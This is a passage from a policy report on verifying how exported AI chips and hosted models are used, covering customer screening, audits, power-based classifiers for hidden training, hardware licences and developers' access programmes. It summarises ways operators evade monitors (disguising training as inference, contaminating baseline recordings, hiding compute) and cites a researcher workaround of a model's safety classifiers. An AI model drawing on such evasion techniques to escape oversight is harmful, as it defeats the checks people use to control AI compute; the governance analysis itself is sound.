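Sellers already run know-your-customer checks, which mostly involve collecting documents to confirm that a buyer isn't a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald propose going further when a sale looks risky, for example when the order doesn't fit the buyer's business. The seller would check the firm, its owners and its directors against the government's lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. It would then search for connections the buyer didn't mention. Commercial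 services such as WireScreen do this by combing through company filings. In the Johor case, a search might reveal that the family's holding company shares a director and an address with a Shenzhen cloud provider.

These services depend on their data, so they are weakest for companies that are new or registered where ownership records are private. A smuggler can also pay a local businessman with a clean record to own the company on paper. Someone can also control a company through a loan or a long contract, which would not appear in a register of shareholders. A search before the first shipment can't catch a later change of owner, though the seller can repeat the search before each new shipment.

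Under § 744.24, the Johor data centre also has to investigate its tenants. To check that work, the American seller could ask for the customer list and run the same searches. The data centre might reasonably hesitate to give that list to a supplier that also sells to its competitors.

### Checking the checkers

An outside auditor could solve that problem by seeing the list and reporting only whether the screening was adequate. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors review exporters' files to confirm that the exporters investigated their customers as BIS guidance requires and didn't avoid awkward questions. Exporters would upload a standard report on each large customer to a BIS platform, where software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records. If the records showed 4,000 chips going to Johor and there was no report on the buyer, the platform would alert a BIS official.

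An audit would expose a seller that skipped the screening. A seller could still split a large order among several related buyers to keep each sale below the reporting threshold. A careful seller fooled by a good front company would pass the audit, because the auditor examines the seller's diligence and not the buyer's honesty. The medium rating depends a lot on whether auditors look beyond the file, for instance by asking someone in Johor whether the owner actually runs the business.

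BIS would also have to decide who picks and pays the auditors. If the exporter does, an auditor who keeps finding problems may lose the client, a familiar difficulty in financial auditing. BIS could assign auditors itself and recheck some of their reports. As with the inspector's 59 serial numbers, if 5 percent of an auditor's reports were badly wrong, rechecking 59 would probably turn one up, as long as BIS's staff could recognise it. Auditors would also need the right to see the Johor firm's records and visit its building. A private American auditor has no such right in Malaysia unless the firm agrees, so the seller would have to write it into the contract before shipping the chips.

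## Can a supplier know what a chip is used for?

Counting the chips in the Johor hall and tracing the tenants' owners would not have revealed that the drug-research tenant worked for a foreign military at weekends. AI chips mostly multiply large grids of numbers, whatever the numbers represent. A hospital's model for finding tumours in scans and an army's model for finding tanks in aerial photographs can have the same design, run the same training code and draw the same power. The training images differ, but even they may not reveal how the model will be used. A model trained to detect vehicles in drone footage can be used to count traffic or choose targets, and its owner might decide which only after training, when the model is running on a computer in another country.

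How well a supplier can check a condition on use therefore depends on what the condition says. The table lists four claims a customer might have to support, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No customer rents more than a set amount of computing | Rental logs, bills, ownership records | Good at one provider, poor across several |
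| The chips ran finished models (inference) and did not train new ones | Power readings, the chips' own sensors | Good in small experiments, weaker against some disguises |
| The chips did only the work the customer declared | Records signed by the chips, re-running samples of the work | Some parts on sale, no complete system |
| The work had no military purpose | Contracts, staff, funding, intelligence reports | No measurement of a chip can show it |

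### Asking the customer

The cheapest method is to ask customers what they do and check whether the answer makes sense. Avellar and Grunewald propose that large customers declare their line of business, the work they plan to run and the regions where they will deploy it. An auditor who knows the country would compare these declarations with the company register, annual reports and accounts. For example, a small biology laboratory that suddenly rented thousands of chips would prompt further questions.

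Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a front company can choose a business that explains a large order. A company that says it is building a general-purpose chatbot, for example, can explain an order of almost any size. They think the check works best in countries where diversion is unlikely, or alongside other checks. They count Malaysia as a high-risk country, so a seller there shouldn't rely on this check alone.

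### Capping the amount

A supplier that can't tell what the work is for can still limit how much of it a customer does. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each large customer's computing twice a year, using this formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds in use × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. A provider that can't measure this can assume a standard figure. An auditor would then compare the total with the provider's bills and its records of which customer had which machines.

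They rate these audits medium. A complicit provider can falsify the logs and bills, and a customer can spread its work across several honest providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as American banks do to detect fraud.

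The November rule caps the speed of the chips that a data centre provides to Chinese-headquartered companies, not the number of operations the chips perform. A speed cap is easier to audit because an inspector needs only the number and model of the chips and doesn't have to estimate how much they are used.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

The November cap of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 760 H200s, or about the same number of older H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. It allows only 300 to 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 to 40,000, depending on the version.

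The cap allows the same number of operations whatever the chip model. Dividing it by the bit length gives the speed, which for 16-bit numbers is 12,000,000 ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a tenant at the cap could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Real training runs lose time to memory and communication, and at 40 percent utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, the total would be about 9.5 × 10²⁴.

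| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | Time needed at the cap, at 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 5.8 × 10²³ | About three weeks |
| EU threshold for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | About 13 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About four years |
| US reporting threshold of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | More than ten years |

Training in 8-bit numbers, which recent chips support, could roughly halve these times. Figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek allow another comparison, without a guess about utilisation. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. A tenant with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months, though DeepSeek's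 figure leaves out its earlier experiments.

The cap would stop a Chinese tenant in Johor from training a leading model from scratch in any useful time, but the tenant could still train a model that would have been good two years ago, or adapt somebody else's. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight, that is about two weeks' work at the cap. An army that wanted a model for reading intelligence reports would probably start by fine-tuning an existing one. A cap on quantity is therefore a poor way to tell whether a tenant is working for the military, though it is a fair check on whether the tenant is training a frontier model.

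### Telling training from inference

Some proposed agreements would restrict training but allow inference, and physical measurements can help tell them apart. In inference, a chip runs data forward through a model to get an answer. In training, it also works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together about once a second. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, power use at Meta's data centre swung by tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

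In April 2026 Ansari cited a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against users trying to fool them. Several researchers have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. These readings don't reveal the customer's code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. At that rate, if all 500 of the Johor firm's eight-chip servers were running inference, about 15 would be wrongly flagged at any moment.

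Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. In each round, they tested it on a type of disguise it had never seen. It caught 95 percent of these on average, but only 43 to 87 percent when the evader had studied the previous version of the classifier and designed around it. It detected at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because a large training run needs many chips.

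The Johor data centre could use a classifier like this on its tenants now, as long as it, not the tenants, controls the machines' operating system. But the American seller couldn't trust the results, because the data centre could send it false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need new hardware protection for the readings, signatures on them in transit, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring program.

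An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth, which hides a light form of fine-tuning among decoy inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief power dip during the parameter update raised this to at least 98 percent.

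Both of these classifiers learn to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training slipped into a day of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the 4,000 chips in the Johor hall would produce nearly 11,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is weak evidence of the true rate.

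The method also depends on the initial recording containing only honest work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one hidden run and raised no alarm on honest work. It still detected training that ran openly, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working. In a rental business, tenants change their work all the time, and each change may need a new recording.

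A cheaper option is one meter on the building's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter that takes two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of large training runs that made no attempt to hide. An operator could hide from most five-minute readings by varying how much work the chips did in each cycle, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, this kind of training also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

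These results come from simulated power data in which one job used 90 percent of the computing power. That might describe a laboratory's own data centre, but in Johor dozens of tenants might share the supply, and many of them would be training models legally. Finding training there would be unsurprising, and finding only inference would not rule out military use, because an army that picks targets with a finished model is doing inference.

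### Measuring how much work is hidden

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data, the number format and the clock speed the operator sets. An operator can therefore run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

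That is a theoretical limit, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 41 percent. If H200s behaved similarly, the Johor firm could hide the equivalent of 1,640 chips, more than twice the November cap. The limit fell to 5.9 percent, or about 236 chips, when the inspector could re-run the declared work at known chip settings and the operator accepted the other restrictions in the analysis. But to re-run a tenant's work, an inspector needs the tenant's code and data, which a drug company would be reluctant to hand over.

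### Limits built into the chip

Hardware could enforce some conditions directly or produce better evidence. Ansari's survey covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates each as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. Those deployable now mostly rely on records, inspections and administrative controls, such as billing data and the power to suspend an account. Most mechanisms that would prove facts about the computation itself still need research.

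CNAS has proposed limiting how fast chips exchange data, because training a large model means constantly combining results from thousands of chips. BIS asked for comment on an idea that would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second outside it. H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second. If the limit held, the seller would know that the chips couldn't work as one large training cluster, but not what each group was doing.

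Ansari rates such limits as speculative if built into chips but near-term if applied to the surrounding network equipment. Milder limits have failed to prevent large training runs. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 linked H800s, which have slower connections. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a limit designed today would have to work on the training methods of the early 2030s.

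### Licences that expire

The offline licences that CNAS proposed would let a supplier reconsider access after delivery. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls essential circuitry and accepts a refill of its allowance only if the refill carries a valid digital signature. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up half a percent of an H100. In a RAND version, a chip whose licence had lapsed would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already uses a similar commercial model, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

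A valid licence shows only that whoever holds the signing key approved more computing, but renewing it gives the supplier a regular occasion to ask questions. The seller could renew the Johor firm's licences each quarter if an audit of its tenants went well, and withhold them if the firm refused the audit. This would work even on a chip with no outside connection, where location checks don't work.

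Ansari's survey found no working prototype of Petrie's design. A buyer with the chip in hand could try to reuse an old licence, disturb the voltage at the moment the chip checks a signature, or probe the circuits for secrets. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle stop commercial cheats, and that a state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on individual chips but not on thousands. A state could do more damage by inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, because the flaw would affect every chip made. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA does with its equipment, instead of chips that nobody can break.

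### Signed records of the work

Recent Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed environment that even the machine's owner can't read. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing" to customers with sensitive data. Attestation can cover the software a chip has loaded as well as the chip's identity, so a customer could in principle show a regulator, without handing over the model, that it had not trained on a forbidden dataset.

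Ansari rates this use as still needing research, partly because the protection did not extend to work spread over several chips. That objection is weakening. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports that in March 2026 Corvex put into production a system with encrypted links between chips. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes protecting AI work from end to end across AI chips and the ordinary processors beside them. Both are commercial privacy tools, but a frontier training run would need the protection to hold across thousands of chips.

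The same technology can make checking harder. A tenant in a sealed environment is hidden from the data centre too, so the Johor firm would be less able to notice odd behaviour. It would need to make signed statements a condition of renting. Even then, a signature shows which program ran but little about its purpose, and nothing about chips that the tenant left out of the arrangement.

Proofs of training would go further and show that a particular model came from a particular training process. The developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters during training and records which data it used between copies. A checker then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and sees whether each result matches the next saved copy. In a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the chip's firmware would also periodically store a digital fingerprint of the parameters. Inspectors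 could then collect some of the chips and check whether every fingerprint belonged to a run the developer had declared.

If this worked, it would catch the drug-research tenant's weekend job, because fingerprints of an image-recognition model would not match a declaration about molecules. The inspectors would know that the tenant had lied and could then ask who the model was for. But researchers haven't yet shown that such proofs are both secure and efficient. Because the developer's data and methods are valuable, the inspectors would also have to repeat the training somewhere both sides trusted, such as the cluster of computers that Shavit suggests.

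### Rules that can change after the sale

The most ambitious proposal would put a second processor beside each chip to monitor what it does. Ammann and Dalrymple's tamper-proof enclosures follow this design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, and the second processor is known as a "guarantee processor". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that this processor sits between the chip and everything outside, so it can see all the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign records of the work, or block work that broke a set of rules.

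Because the rules are software, the parties could update them. A seller might begin with a cap on operations, then lower it as training methods improved or add a requirement that any large model pass a safety test before leaving the chip. But this makes control over updates very valuable. Ansari describes a proposal under which all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments would have to approve certain operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the processor's requirements. Without one, an owner could keep using an expired licence by setting the date back.

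Of all these mechanisms, flexHEG could support the widest range of claims, including which data a model learned from and that the chip had no spare capacity for anything else. But it couldn't reveal a customer's intentions. A rule against training on labelled pictures of tanks would be easy to write, but a customer could evade it by training on pictures of lorries, then training the same model on tanks using a computer without the enclosure.

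The flexHEG design is at an early stage. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough, because chip companies rush products out and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. Where two blocs distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with a guarantee processor from each bloc, so that the device locks if the processors disagree.

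Someone would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For a batch of 100 it would be under 10 percent, so they add other safeguards, such as giving each customer a random assortment of devices. How much a small batch matters depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Training a frontier model in secret would take a large number of compromised chips, while fine-tuning or running a forbidden model would take only a few, and one might be enough to steal a model.

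None of this could be ready in time for the chips in the Johor order, which have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register AI chips that lack the mechanism and look for stockpiles of them in undeclared data centres. While those older chips remained useful, their owners would still need logs, inspections and power meters to show how they were using them.

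## Can access to models depend on users' conduct?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can read users' work directly, while an inspector in Johor would have to guess at it from power readings. If the drug-research tenant did its weekend job on a hosted model, uploading aerial photographs and asking which vehicles were tanks, the developer would have the request and the answer in plain text, along with the account holder's name, payment details, network address and past usage. It could refuse that request and still answer the tenant's questions about molecules. A chip seller with the same suspicion could only withhold service or the next order.

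### What a developer can see and do

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how they work on Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request, for instance to chain several software flaws into an attack, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Amazon researchers still found a way around them. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

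A developer can also ask a user for identification, cap an account's usage, or ban the account. It can offer one model on two sets of terms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

Developers want to know who is using their models because they can't always tell from a request what it is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the studio was advertising the profiles as human. Similarly, a company testing its own network and a thief planning to break into it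 may ask a model the same question.

### Verified users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the classifiers for security professionals who prove who they are. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
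| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and attests that it protects its accounts. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks and show that it does red-team work. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

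These documents are evidence about the user. Anthropic gathers evidence about conduct by recording members' requests and the model's answers, though it exempts some organisations. The scheme resembles the validated end-user programme for data centres, which also vets a buyer once and then relies on logs. But it is easier to enforce, because Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and the member has no copy of the model to keep using.

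OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Members who don't do this return to standard access. The passkey makes it harder for someone else to use a verified member's account. In its application form for organisations, OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

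For biology, OpenAI asks applicants for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its less restricted life-science service is open only to select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI first reviews their biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It also limits GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to eligible institutions (OpenAI's *Request access*). The drug-research firm in Johor could easily describe a suitable purpose. But a developer, unlike a chip seller, can compare that purpose with the firm's actual requests.

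Honest applicants can fail these checks too. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. In the OpenAI user forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a reply signed as OpenAI support staff says that applicants who fail cyber verification cannot retry or appeal. The user who complained had been waiting for access before buying a larger OpenAI plan.

Anthropic's programme page gives no count of applicants refused or members removed, so it is hard to tell how well the vetting works. Encouragingly, by September Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy two of its Mythos models, although several Chinese companies had been copying the models it sells to everyone. But those companies may just have found the other models easier to copy.

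### Chosen customers and the June order

Developers also release their strongest models in stages, starting with customers they choose. But on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order came after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' technique, which Anthropic considered minor.

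Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut off both models for everyone. Its controls could distinguish a request to write malware from a request to fix a website, but they weren't set up to check whether a user was Canadian or American.

On 26 June the US Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June but can reimpose them (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

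In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process. It has since greatly widened access to its Mythos models. By October, verified individuals on ordinary paid plans could use the newer ones for defensive work.

### Controlling the weights or the access

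The June order was legally new because it treated using a model over the internet as an export. This contradicted the BIS advisory opinions that had also left chip rental uncontrolled. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

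The earlier American control, created by the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to export the weights (parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones, since controlling those would achieve little. BIS never enforced the requirement, and it deleted the control's category, ECCN 4E091, in the same November 2026 rule that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster.

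The repeal probably changed little for ordinary customers, who never receive the weights of a closed model because developers have a strong commercial reason to keep them. The control would have mattered more when a developer wanted to place a copy in a foreign data centre, where local staff or a local government might gain access to it. BIS can still try to restrict a particular company by letter, as it did in June, if the courts allow it.

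China is also drafting controls on models. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which let customers' software send requests to a model. So a Chinese developer might need a licence to install a restricted model in the Johor data centre, but not to serve a customer in Johor from servers in Hangzhou. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

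This approach lets Beijing decide where copies of a model go and leaves each company to decide what its users may do with it. It is also easier to enforce than the June order, because officials can ask where a model is running without having to identify every user.

### Banned owners and false accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025 its terms have also barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't serve. This resembles the headquarters test for chips, except that a private company sets and enforces the rule.

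Chinese developers have a strong reason to get around conditions on access. They can send a stronger model a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude for this purpose. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its restrictions.

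Much of this traffic passes through resellers. They open accounts under false names, often with stolen payment cards or passwords, and sell access to people the developer has barred. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. By September Anthropic had identified distillation by seven Chinese companies, and its report gives figures for five.

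| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period (2026) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

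A limit on each account would do little against this. Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts, so each sent an average of about 13 requests a day, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. The developer has to notice that the accounts are connected, for example because they share a payment method or send similar requests at the same times.

Bans hinder these companies somewhat, but they can easily replace accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Blocking requests may work better. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Even so, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5, according to the US advisory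 described below.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It had banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Only 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, which the article treats as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one. The figures aren't enough to show this, since many of the banned accounts may have been fakes whose owners would never appeal. But the successful appeals mean that, by its own reckoning, Anthropic wrongly shut out at least 42,000 account holders, and some honest users presumably didn't bother to appeal.

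In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies want developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, to share what they find with cloud companies and one another, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers would spoil a copier's training data without warning them, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

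Barred users include criminals as well as rival developers. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

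### Whether copying is cheating

According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They are right that it is standard. Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful. It isn't illegal in itself, though American developers' terms forbid using it to build a competitor. Fortune (2026) describes an argument over the line between copying and normal industry practice, and notes that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

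Anthropic replies that it objects to covert copying without permission, usually by fraud. That distinction seems fair. But the ethical dispute hardly matters for a scheme of conditional access, because either way the buyers broke the terms millions of times before the seller stopped them.

It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, so it has reasons to emphasise the damage, and only Anthropic holds its logs. The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. But they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and Anthropic didn't release it until that September, well after R1 came out. Later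 versions of DeepSeek's models could have been trained on its outputs. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developments who call it one factor among several.

### Reading customers' work

To judge conduct, a developer has to keep and sometimes read what its customers write, which may include unpublished research, source code or a client's legal papers. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain their Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

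Anthropic's investigators also see a lot of innocent work. In one 30-day sweep of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, they found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. They also saw work by people who had never signed up with Anthropic, because Moonshot had been secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of those customers, probably someone linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

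That case shows that a hosted model is much better than a chip for checking end use, since a power meter would not have revealed a surveillance job. But the customer thought the footage was going to a Chinese company, when it was going to an American one that shares intelligence with the authorities and published a description of it. Anthropic argues that developers can use what they see of such work to warn governments about threats they would otherwise miss. A foreign ministry or a drug company could take that as a reason to avoid hosted models.

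Developers have some ways to limit the intrusion. Software can do most of the reading and pass only flagged requests to a person. Anthropic is also preparing an option that would let eligible organisations store the retained data on cloud systems they control. It already lets some customers have no data retained. Retaining no data protects privacy best, but it removes the evidence. Anthropic says researchers linked to states of concern have abused such arrangements.

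### What open-weight rivals do to the terms

Customers who object to monitoring or identity checks can avoid both by running an open-weight model on their own machines. The best open-weight models trail the strongest hosted ones by some months. Demanding conditions therefore work only for tasks that the developer's model does better, and only until an open model catches up. After that, they mostly burden honest users, because dishonest users will have switched to open models.

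This limit applied to the June order. Anthropic tested whether other models could find the software flaws that had alarmed the government, and several could, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which comes from a family of open-weight models. Licensing Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from anyone, however well Anthropic checked nationality. Mythos 5 was a better candidate for licensing, since Anthropic said it could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Security firms therefore had a good reason to accept background checks to use it.

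Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, shortens the time a developer can control who uses its model's abilities. If a Chinese company trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, people Anthropic has banned can get some of Claude's abilities without its classifiers. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects.

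## What nuclear supply conditions achieved and missed

Governments have attached conditions to nuclear exports since the 1950s. Some buyers have complied, some have cheated, and a few have disputed what the conditions meant or abandoned them. Nuclear goods are dual-use, much like AI chips. A research reactor also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

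### The bargain

Under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" policy, the United States began supplying reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, partly to check that such promises were kept. According to early rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the agency could send inspectors only to its own projects, unless the parties to a deal or the country concerned asked for them.

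The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspection the general rule. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Text of the Treaty*. The article also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing the technology. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice.

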